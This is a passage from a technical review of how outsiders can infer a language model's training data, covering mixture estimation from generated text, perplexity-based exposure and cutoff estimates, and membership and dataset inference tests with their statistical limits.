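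For StarCoder, a code model, the estimates are too poor to use. They put Python at 27% when its true share is 9%, and Java at zero when its true share is 13%. The average error of 1.8 percentage points per language is close to the worst possible, because the absolute errors between two lists of shares can't add up to more than 200 points, which limits the average across 87 languages to 2.3. Luo and colleagues nonetheless argue that the average error is low enough to show that the method still rules out irrelevant languages.

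The three models in the 17-domain test all trained on the Pile, so a reliable method should give nearly the same estimates for each. The estimates for Common Crawl were 49%, 53% and 61%, all well above the true 34%. For GitHub, whose true share is 9%, the estimate was 4% for GPT-Neo and 18% for the larger Pythia model. Comparing those two estimates would wrongly suggest that Pythia's developers used four times as much code. The estimates for the two LLaMA-1 models, which also share a mixture, differed by no more than three percentage points on each of the six broad domains.

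The correction adds only 0.9 to 3.9 points across five models. On OLMo-1B, averaging the classifier's output scores 92.8%, and the correction raises this to 94.5%. The choice of classifier matters much more. Replacing DistilBERT with a simple neural network lowers the OLMo-1B score to 74.5%. This is because, as the two-domain example shows, the correction has little to fix when the classifier is good and magnifies other errors when the classifier is poor.

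When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains, accuracy fell from 94% to 20% on OLMo-1B and from 95% to 42% on LLaMA-1 7B. C4 and Common Crawl text are so alike that this resembles the 55% and 45% case. Merging the two domains restores the accuracy, but the share of each is then unknown. An outsider can spot this problem before generating any text, because two domains that the classifier can't separate have nearly identical rows in the confusion matrix.

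Choosing the prompts is harder. Neutral prompts scored 94% on OLMo-1B, compared with 23% for both expository and coding prompts, but on Amber they scored 79% and conversational prompts scored 92%. Someone who doesn't know the true mixture can't tell which kind of prompt will work better for a given model. A sensible precaution is to repeat the estimate with several plausible neutral prompts and treat the spread of results as a minimum for the uncertainty.

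### Comparison with guessing

Luo and colleagues report gains of up to 55 points over the best alternative, but the alternatives are membership tests that they adapted to a different purpose, and many of these score about the same as an equal split between the domains. A more demanding comparison is with guesses that ignore the model, such as the "all web" guess mentioned earlier. General-purpose mixtures tend to be alike, so an outsider could also copy the published mixture of another model. The last two columns here follow from the true shares in Luo and colleagues' own tables:

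| Model | LLMSurgeon | Copying OLMo-1B's mixture | Guessing "all web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 95.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 94.3% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 76.9% |

The Olmo 3 row is the most important because Luo and colleagues fixed all their choices before testing that model. They had picked the classifier, the prompts and the number of reference documents after comparing results on several of the older models, so the scores for those models are probably inflated. On Olmo 3, copying a mixture from an older model did slightly better than analysing the new one, so the 86% overlap is no evidence that the method recovered any information from the model.

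The method would still be valuable if it could detect an unusual mixture, which copying never can. Luo and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on three mixtures of seven domains:

| Mixture | LLMSurgeon | Guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 75% web | 87.5% | 53.6% |
| 40% web, 20% books, the rest even | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| 70% books | 50.2% | 44.3% |

So the method did well on the mixture most people would have guessed and badly on the strangest one. The overlap there was 50.2%, so the estimated share of books can't have been higher than that, which makes it at least 20 points too low. These tests kept C4 and Common Crawl separate, which probably reduced accuracy somewhat, but the two made up only 10% of the book-heavy mixture. More encouragingly, the estimated share of toxic text rose with the true share when Luo and colleagues added such text to the training data and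 to the list of domains.

### What went wrong on Olmo 3

The two largest errors on Olmo 3 were for books, estimated at 3.4% against a supposed true share of 12.6%, and Wikipedia, estimated at 8.3% against 0.04%. The Wikipedia estimate is about 200 times too high. The error for books is harder to judge, because Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has no separate source of books.

According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 12.6% is the share of academic PDFs in a small version of the mixture that they used for experiments. The share in the final version is 13.6%. The 2.6% that Luo and colleagues list under Stack Exchange is web pages about mathematics. Luo and colleagues evidently fitted Olmo 3's sources into their six categories as best they could. They seem to have done the same for OLMo 2, whose true mixture they give as 1.5% books and 0.3% Stack Exchange, although Shi and colleagues list neither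 among its sources. A classifier trained on real books would not be expected to label scientific papers as books. But the arXiv category would have suited those papers well, and its estimate was only 0.1%, so the method still missed most of the academic text.

Document length is a likely reason. The average PDF in Olmo 3's final mixture has about 9,600 tokens, compared with 1,400 for a web page and 800 for a code file. If the generated text reflects how often each kind of document occurs, PDFs should be rare and code common:

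| Source | Share of tokens | Share of documents | LLMSurgeon estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Academic PDFs ("books") | 13.6% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Code | 6.9% | 13.6% | 12.4% |

For PDFs and code, the estimates are much closer to the shares of documents. The whole estimate has an overlap of 90.5% when scored against document shares, instead of 86.4%. The copied mixture would score 97.5%, so the comparison with guessing doesn't improve. Document length might also explain part of the error on LLM-jp, which also trained on many PDFs. If so, an outsider should report these estimates as shares of documents, or convert them using typical document lengths.

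Mid-training is another possible cause. If Luo and colleagues generated text from the finished base model, that model had recently been trained on a mixture with about 20% code and many general-knowledge questions, and its output may lean towards its most recent training data. This could explain the high code estimate and perhaps some of the text that was classified as Wikipedia. Running the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training would help distinguish between these explanations, because an effect of document length should appear in both.

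### Unlisted domains, synthetic text and chat models

The method divides 100% of the text among the domains on its list, so text from any other domain inflates the listed domains' shares. For example, if a model's output is 60% web, 20% code and 20% chat logs, and the first classifier from the worked example labels half of the chat logs as web, the observed web share is 68%. The method then estimates 69% web and 31% code, which overstates code by 11 points even though the estimate fits the observed shares perfectly.

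Something similar may have affected the tests on the Pile. Luo and colleagues removed five of its 22 domains from their list for copyright reasons, but the models had trained on the full dataset. Any generated text resembling the missing domains had to be assigned to one of the remaining 17, and the estimated share for Common Crawl, the broadest of these, was far too high.

The fit won't reveal an unlisted domain, so the best way to find one is to read a few hundred generated texts, starting with those for which no category scores clearly higher than the rest. If many of them are similar, they need a category of their own. This won't find every unlisted domain, because a classifier can give one category a high score even when the text is unlike anything in its training data.

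Synthetic text causes similar trouble because it often fits none of the categories well. The confusion matrix records how the classifier treats human-written text, so it can't correct the classifier's mistakes on synthetic text. Signs of synthetic text include repeated templates, long runs of questions and answers, and the stock phrases of chat assistants. An outsider could add a synthetic category, using Olmo 3's public mid-training data as reference text, but another developer's synthetic text may look different.

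With a chat model, the procedure usually fails at the first step. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* reports that a chat model given a single token tends to answer with something like "Hello, how can I help you?" An estimate based on 100,000 such greetings would be that the training data is 100% English, which is obviously wrong. If the outsider asks for varied text instead, the output looks more natural, but its languages and subjects depend on the requests, and its style depends on post-training.

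Such text can reveal something about the post-training data. The same study collected answers from seven chat models to a shared set of prompts and trained a small classifier to tell each pair of models apart. This worked for every pair except DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, where the classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to guessing. One explanation is that DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers. To test whether this could have such an effect, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. A stronger classifier's accuracy in telling the Qwen model from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't give the share of any part of DeepSeek's data.

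The code from Luo and colleagues includes a script for closed models, so anyone with an account can get estimated percentages for the training mixture of GPT, Claude or Gemini. But their benchmark includes only open models, and nobody has measured how accurate the estimates are for closed ones.

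## Estimating exposure from perplexity

The more of a language or subject a developer puts into the training data, the better the model usually predicts it. An outsider who can get token probabilities can therefore try to estimate how much Thai, Python or 2019 news was in the training data from the model's average loss on a sample of such text. Unlike the methods in the previous section, this needs no classifier, because the outsider chooses texts whose language or subject is already known. But many things besides exposure affect the loss, and separating them takes careful comparisons. These estimates average over hundreds or thousands of texts. Using perplexity to decide whether a single document was in the training data is harder, and the next section covers it.

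### Bits per byte

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes out of the text. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte passage exactly the same probability, with a total loss of 800 bits:

| | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 200 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.8 |

Model B has a much worse perplexity although it predicted the passage just as well. Dividing by bytes removes this difference, since the passage has the same number of bytes for every model. For a text of $B$ bytes and $N$ tokens,

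$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) = \frac{N}{B}\times \text{bits per token}$$

Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Trained models typically need around one bit per byte for English, so most of that gap must close during training, but it isn't clear how much remains. An outsider can't subtract a fixed correction, because the best vocabulary size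 was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. The safest comparisons are between models that share a tokenizer, such as Pythia and the first OLMo.

Bits per byte also fails for comparing languages within one model. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this on BLOOM, a multilingual model with documented language shares, using translations of the same sentences into Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Russian had the best perplexity, although BLOOM's training data contained very little of it. The tokenizer splits an unfamiliar script into many small pieces, some of them easy to predict, which lowers the average loss per token. Chinese had the worst bits per byte, although it had the second-largest share of the training data, because it expresses the same content in fewer bytes and each byte therefore carries more information.

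Only the total loss on each translated sentence, without normalization, ranked the four languages in order of their training shares. This measure assumes that a sentence and its translation contain the same amount of information. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that choosing a different paraphrase can reverse a ranking. In an English–German test with two independent German translations, *Apples to Apples?* found that the ranking stabilized after about 500 sentences, so the objection matters mostly for small samples.

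### Solving for the amount of data

Turning a loss into an amount of data requires a curve. If the loss on some kind of text falls with the number of training tokens $D$ of that kind as

$$L = E + A\,D^{-b} \quad\text{then}\quad D = \left(\frac{A}{L-E}\right)^{1/b}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. An outsider can estimate $E$, $A$ and $b$ by training small models on known amounts of text and fitting the curve.

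The result is very sensitive to the floor. Take a hypothetical loss of 0.80 bits per byte, a floor of 0.60 and $b = 0.3$. If the floor is really 0.62, the gap between loss and floor shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18, and with $A$ and $b$ unchanged the inferred amount of data is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.18}\right)^{1/0.3} \approx 1.42$$

A change of 0.02 in the loss floor raises the estimate by 42%. The effect grows as the loss falls, and at a loss of 0.65 the same change multiplies the estimate by 5.5. The method is therefore least reliable for the text a model has learned best, which for most models is English web text.

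In practice, refitting the rest of the curve after changing the floor would partly compensate for the change. When *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) raised the assumed floor of its fit from 1.55 to 1.85, this mainly rescaled one exponent. Curves with different floors can thus agree closely over the range of the calibration models and diverge beyond it. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured this divergence on synthetic data and found that two curves that fitted almost equally well differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied for reaching the same loss, far outside the fitted range. On four published datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. Those figures are for compute, but an outsider who calibrates on small models and inverts the loss of a large one is extrapolating in the same way.

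The floor can't be higher than the lowest loss that any model has reached on the same text, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) imposes this cap on its fits. But the cap can still leave the estimate very uncertain. If the best model in the example had reached 0.70, the floor could be anywhere up to 0.70, and a floor of 0.70 implies ten times as much data as a floor of 0.60. The floor may also differ between developers' data, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) estimates a separate one for each pretraining dataset.

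Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, tried a version of this inversion for 252 languages. They trained 1,989 small models on one language each, with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, and fitted a curve for each language. They then trained over 8,000 multilingual models and converted each one's loss into the number of tokens a single-language model would have needed to match it. Because they knew the true amounts, their results show how far off an outsider's estimate would have been. With 1 million tokens in the target language, adding text in similar languages had the same effect as adding up to 33% more target-language text. With 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages had the same effect as removing 63% of the target text in their largest models and 88% in their smallest, so an outsider would have estimated 370 million or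 120 million tokens instead of a billion. This error was smaller in larger models, and the largest had only 45 million parameters, so it is probably smaller still in current models.

### Comparing models and texts

Loss is more informative when several models are compared on the same text, because the difficulty of the text affects all of them. Suppose model X needs 0.70 bits per byte on English and 0.95 on Thai, while model Y needs 0.72 and 0.80. Y is slightly worse on English but much better on Thai, which suggests that Thai played a larger part in its training than in X's. Without the English scores, Y's better result on Thai might only mean that Y is the stronger model overall.

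The same comparison works for domains. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes a convenient set of texts, the 18,523 documents that the OLMo 3 developers used to monitor perplexity during training. They include books, web pages, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Most come from well-known public datasets, so another developer may have trained on some of these exact documents. Newly published text of the same kinds would avoid this problem.

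When only one model is available, the outsider has to compare different texts, and each text needs a control that matches it in everything except the property of interest. For languages, the control can be a translation. For code, a control is hard to find, as *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa et al., 2025) shows. The paper measured the perplexity of 2,254 files in 14 programming languages, taken from projects whose licences Meta had excluded from LLaMA's training data. Languages with a larger share of LLaMA's training projects did not have significantly lower perplexity (a rank correlation of −0.44). With only 14 languages, significance required a correlation beyond about −0.53, so a real effect may have gone undetected. But Shell had the highest perplexity in all 18 models tested, and it's more likely that Shell scripts are hard to predict than that every developer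 included too few of them.

### Effective cutoff dates

Dated versions of the same document are unusually good controls. A Wikipedia article from March 2020 and the same article from April 2020 have nearly the same subject, style and difficulty. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used this to find what they call a model's effective cutoff for a source, meaning the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The procedure has four steps:

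1. Collect 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Tokenizers and model quality matter little here, because the model is only compared with itself. The results were often years earlier than the developers' dates:

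| Model | Date of the Wikipedia copy in its data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo | Early 2023 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| Falcon-RW | None; Wikipedia's own site excluded | About January 2020 |

Cheng and colleagues searched the public training data to find out why some estimated cutoffs differed from the official dates. Common Crawl releases contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites, and the developers' deduplication software had missed them. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data dated from before 2023, even though the developers had added a complete copy from that year. Pythia matched its official date because its dataset included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data had an earlier and less distinct cutoff.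 The estimated cutoffs barely changed with model size, and testing a few hundred articles gave about the same results as testing 5,000.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the Wikipedia method with a simpler one. They prompted base models with "In 2019 there", varying the year, and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was", "were") or the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). They estimated the training cutoff as the first year for which the past tense was less likely. Across 13 base models, this estimate differed from the official cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. For the larger OLMo 2 model, whose data ran to December 2023, the Wikipedia method gave a cutoff of September 2018.

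The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, since Cheng and colleagues set out to measure which versions of a source dominate the data, not when the data ends. The two dates are best used together. A model with a tense-based date of 2023 and a Wikipedia date of 2019 probably has recent data and a great deal of old web text. Neither date gives the share of text from any particular year. A chat model's answer when asked what year it is can reflect its fine-tuning data instead. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, and they settled on 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data, only after fine-tuning.

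Comparing different texts from different periods is less reliable than comparing versions of one text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. The models' bits per byte began to rise around the intended cutoff dates, but this did not rule out leakage of some later text. Old documents could also have a high loss because of their style, even if the model's training data covers the events they describe. In *Chronologic* (2026), models trained mainly on modern text sometimes did worse than chance at picking out authentic period answers, apparently because the modern-sounding alternatives were more probable.

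### Confounders and their controls

Scoring the same text with several models deals with inherent difficulty. Transfer between languages is harder to remove, because a model learns some of its Catalan from Spanish. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to measure such effects. In the notation used above, with $N$ for the number of parameters, their curve is

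$$L = E + C\,N^{-c} + A\,D_{\text{eff}}^{-b}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the amount of text in the target language, $D_i$ the amount in each of a few languages that help it, and $D_{\text{other}}$ everything else. The weights $\tau$ give the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language, and $S$ discounts repeated text. On held-out language mixtures, this curve explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% when it counted only the target language's own text. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) similarly found that transfer between languages helps explain the loss on English, French, German and Korean.

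Inverting a loss therefore gives $D_{\text{eff}}$, not $D_t$. If a model was trained on 50 billion tokens of Catalan and 200 billion of Spanish, and a Spanish token helps it predict Catalan a fifth as much as a Catalan token does, the inversion gives 90 billion tokens of Catalan. To control for this, the outsider can also score the models on related languages and compare only models that do about equally well on them. Longpre and colleagues found more transfer between languages that share a script or a family, so those languages should be checked first. If the models differ on the related languages, reporting a single estimate for the whole group of languages is safer.

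Model size adds a term $C\,N^{-c}$ to the curve, which acts like a higher floor for smaller models. Misjudging this term by 0.02 bits per byte would cause the same 42% error as in the earlier example. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing models with similar numbers of parameters or by calibrating on several sizes from one family.

Repetition limits what anyone can recover from a loss. Up to one pass over the available text, $S(D) = D$. After that, with $U$ tokens of unique text and a discount rate $\lambda$,

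$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

With 10 billion unique tokens and a hypothetical $\lambda$ of 0.5, four passes count as 25.5 billion tokens and eight as 29.4 billion, and the total can't exceed 30 billion however many passes there are. A small error in the loss would make eight passes look like four, or like twenty. An independent estimate of how much text exists in the language helps, because an inferred amount far above that estimate suggests repetition or transfer.

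Text quality can also make exposure look lower than it was. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained models on English text translated from other languages, and none of them predicted ordinary English as well as models trained on the same amount of native English. If a developer relied on machine translation for Thai, the estimate of Thai exposure would similarly be too low. Test texts can also favour a model because they resemble its training sources. In that study, one of the test sets came from the same web dataset as the native-English models' training data. Scoring samples from several unrelated sources shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of test text, and the reported uncertainty should include that spread.

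Like estimates from generated text, these comparisons should use base models where possible, because post-training can change a model's probabilities more in some domains than in others. If only the chat version is available, the OLMo and Apertus checkpoints can give a rough idea of whether post-training changes the ranking of languages or domains.

### Why rankings are safer than shares

Many developers publish the total size of their training data, so a reliable estimate of $D$ for one language would give its share by simple division. The trouble is that the estimate inherits every error in the curve. A comparison between two models avoids much of this. If X and Y have the same size and tokenizer and follow the same curve for a given text, then

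$$\frac{D_Y}{D_X} = \left(\frac{L_X - E}{L_Y - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

and $A$ drops out. Suppose X has a loss of 0.80 and Y 0.75, again with $b = 0.3$. Moving the floor from 0.50 to 0.62 multiplies the inferred amount for X by 5.5. The ratio between the models changes much less, from 1.8 to 3.0. Their order doesn't change at all, because the model with the lower loss comes out ahead for any floor below both losses and any positive $b$.

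The order can still be wrong if the models differ in some other way, for example if Y's developer used more of a related language or better-edited text. An outsider can look for such differences by scoring more texts, but cannot determine the floor that way.

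## Testing whether particular documents or datasets were used

A model's average loss over thousands of texts gives a rough idea of how much Thai or Python its training data contained. Authors, publishers and researchers often want to know something narrower, such as whether the data included a certain novel, a newspaper's archive or a public dataset. Tests on a single document can't average over many texts, and even the best do only a little better than guessing on ordinary pretraining text. Pooling evidence from many documents helps, but it also requires documents of almost exactly the same kind that the model was not trained on, which outsiders seldom have.

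### How the tests score a document

A membership test computes a score from the model's behaviour on a text and flags the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the fraction of training texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of unseen texts it flags. A looser threshold raises both rates, and the AUC summarises the trade-off over all thresholds.

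The simplest score is the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, warn that it has a high false-positive rate, because a good model also predicts many unseen texts well.

Other scores are meant to adjust for how predictable a text is. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. For example, a 1,000-byte parts catalogue that repeats the same phrases in every row might compress to 200 bytes, and a news article of the same length to 550. If the total loss is 190 for the catalogue and 400 for the article, the catalogue's lower loss makes it look more like training text. Dividing by compressed size gives 0.95 for the catalogue and 0.73 for the article, which reverses the order. This corrects only for repetition within a text, not for wording that is common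 across the web, such as copyright notices.

Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model. If $I_k$ is the set of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{t \in I_k} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose one ten-token text has eight log-probabilities of −1 and two of −3, and another has eight of −0.5 and two of −5. Both have a loss of 1.4. With k set to 20, their scores are −3 and −5, so by this test, the first is more likely to be training text.

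Several newer scores adjust each token's probability to account for the other tokens the model could have predicted at that point. Min-K%++ compares it with the average over the whole vocabulary, and *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) compares it with the model's top prediction. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the loss and reports an improvement of up to 3.5% in average AUC.

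The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, is much more expensive. It measures how hard each document is to predict with and without training on it:

1. Train many reference models, similar to the target model, on random halves of a dataset. About half of the models then train on any given document.
2. Compute the document's loss under every reference model. Fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that didn't.
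3. Compute the loss under the target model, $f_\theta(x)$, and compare how probable it is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(f_\theta(x))}$$

If the models that trained on the document have an average loss of 2.45 on it, the others average 2.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05, then a loss of 2.44 from the target model gives a ratio of about 2. Being easy for every model to predict does not raise a document's ratio, because both distributions shift down together.

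Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge tests by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. A test can have respectable average accuracy and still be unable to identify any single document with confidence. Most of the earlier tests they examined did poorly by this standard.

All of these scores require token probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) presents a test for models that return only text. The test gives the model the opening of a document, samples several continuations and measures how much of the real continuation they contain. The best AUC for a version of GPT-3.5 on Wikipedia articles was 0.64, and newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

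### Why early tests looked more accurate than they were

To measure an AUC, researchers need some texts that they know were in the training data and some that they know were not. For models with undisclosed data, the easiest way to find both was to use dates. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its training texts from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its unseen texts from articles written after 2023. On 32-token passages from WikiMIA, Min-K%++ has an AUC of 0.84 with LLaMA-13B.

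But the two groups also differ in subject matter. An article that mentions the events of 2023 is obviously new, and a simple classifier can identify it by its words without querying the model. In 2024, research teams led by Michael Duan, Debeshee Das and Matthieu Meeus all criticised benchmarks for this reason. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports that these critics found the tests became largely ineffective once the groups matched.

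Kwak and Kim's results show how large the effect is. They ran the same scores on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, a benchmark that takes both groups from the same dataset. With Pythia-12B, the AUC of the loss was 0.65 on WikiMIA and 0.54 on MIMIR's Wikipedia passages, while the AUC of their own score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The passages may differ in other ways, so dates may not explain the whole drop.

Hallinan and colleagues built a harder version of WikiMIA from old and new versions of the same articles, similar to the controls used to estimate cutoff dates. This keeps the topic constant, but the new versions can contain new facts. Papers, including one by Ke and colleagues, still report results on the older kind of benchmark, so a high AUC is weak evidence unless the reader has checked where the unseen texts came from.

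### The likelihood-ratio attack at scale

The weak results on matched texts left open whether the tests were poor or the models retained little trace of individual documents. To examine this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack under nearly ideal conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random samples of the web dataset C4. Most of their tests used 128 reference models with the same design as the target. No outsider could do this for a commercial model, but the results give a rough ceiling on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

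| Target model | Passes over the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 1 | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 1 | 0.689 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.553 |
| 44 million | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million, half as much data | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 10 | 0.797 |

With one pass and the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC never reached 0.7. The only one-pass result above 0.7 was 0.753, for a 140-million-parameter model trained on unusually little data. Adding reference models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

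Developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and increased the model's size, the attack worked better, which suggests that today's higher ratio of data to parameters weakens it. But developers often repeat the sources they value most, and repetition makes text easier to detect. A test that flags more Wikipedia articles than web pages may therefore only show that the developer repeated Wikipedia.

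Results for individual documents were also unstable. Across training runs with different random seeds, the chance that the attack correctly flagged a given training text had an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Longer texts and texts used near the end of training were easier to detect.

### Matched texts in OLMo-Detect

OLMo-Detect, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most careful comparison of the cheaper tests. For nine kinds of text from the OLMo 2 training data, they built matched groups as follows:

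1. Take unseen texts from the same source as the training texts. If the OLMo developers had kept only documents above some quality score, use rejected documents from just below it.
2. Discard an unseen text if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences occur anywhere in the training data.
3. Choose training texts that match the unseen ones in number, length and word frequencies, and in date and quality where possible.
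4. Train a classifier to separate the groups by their words alone. Its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text, so the matching had worked.

The zlib score, which is one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied with a method that learns from labelled examples for the best average AUC, 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66 and Min-K%++ only 0.56, but Min-K%++ has the higher AUC of the two on WikiMIA, which is a good reason to distrust rankings from date-split benchmarks.

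The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. This table gives the AUC averaged over the more effective methods:

| Kind of text | AUC | Average copies of each text in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems with worked reasoning | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 6 |
| Java code | 0.64 | 1 |
| General web pages | 0.62 | 9 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 | 1 |
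| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Math problems from purpose-built datasets are by far the easiest texts to detect. On the largest OLMo 2 model, the zlib score reached 0.99 for GSM8K. The number of copies doesn't explain this, since the web pages had the most. It may be because the problems are so alike that unseen ones are all about equally hard to predict, so even a small drop in loss stands out. On academic papers, the tests did no better than random guessing. Each group contains only 113 to 1,040 texts, so differences of a few hundredths between kinds of text could be due to chance.

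Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones from the same sources. The AUC rose in some cases and fell in others, by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for the loss and fell by 0.31 for the zlib score. So an outsider with poorly matched texts can't assume the mismatch always makes a test look better than it is.

### Pooling the evidence from a whole dataset

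A signal too weak to classify a single document can still be detected across a few thousand. Suppose training texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen texts on average, which gives an AUC of only 0.53. With 2,000 texts in each group, the difference in averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/2000} \approx 0.032$ standard deviations. The gap is therefore over three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500 comparisons.

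This is the principle of dataset inference, which *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, applied to language models. Wu and Cao describe the steps:

1. Collect documents from the suspect dataset and similar documents that were certainly not in the training data, and split both groups in half.
2. Compute many different membership scores for every document.
3. Use the first halves to train a classifier that combines the scores to tell the two groups apart.
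4. Check whether the classifier also separates the second halves. If it does, the developer probably used the dataset.

The last step is valid only if the unseen documents are comparable, because pooling magnifies every difference between the groups. If the unseen texts are newer or less polished, and so score 0.1 standard deviations lower on average, the test gives the same positive result for a dataset the developer never used. Collecting more documents makes this false positive look more certain. A difference of this size is easy to overlook because it changes the AUC by only 0.03, compared with up to 0.42 in OLMo-Detect.

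*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of dataset inference that doesn't need token probabilities. The outsider fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and tests whether the model's behaviour on the rest shifts more than it would for a dataset it wasn't trained on. The method can be applied to closed models whose providers offer fine-tuning, but the outsider still needs something to compare the shift with.

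### Whether a test can prove training

Authors and publishers have sued developers over their use of copyrighted text, but Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no membership test, however accurate, can prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. Proof requires showing that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the text had not been in the data. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore how often the test would flag this text across models trained without it. Estimating that rate requires many models retrained without the text, and nobody outside the company can produce even one.

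Outsiders measure how often a test flags other texts that the model never saw. This is different from the chance that the test would flag a particular document if the model had been trained without it. Suppose a test flags texts that a model predicts well, and half of all models trained without a certain article would happen to predict it well, while none would predict the other unseen articles well. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but for a model trained without this article, the test would have a 50% chance of wrongly indicating that the article was in the training data.

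Choosing the unseen texts more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date are similar, but the earlier ones may not be in the training data either, because the developer could have collected that source a year before the cutoff. The official date may also be wrong. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors compare a published work with its unpublished drafts, but drafts tend to be less polished, and publication changes the rest of the web.

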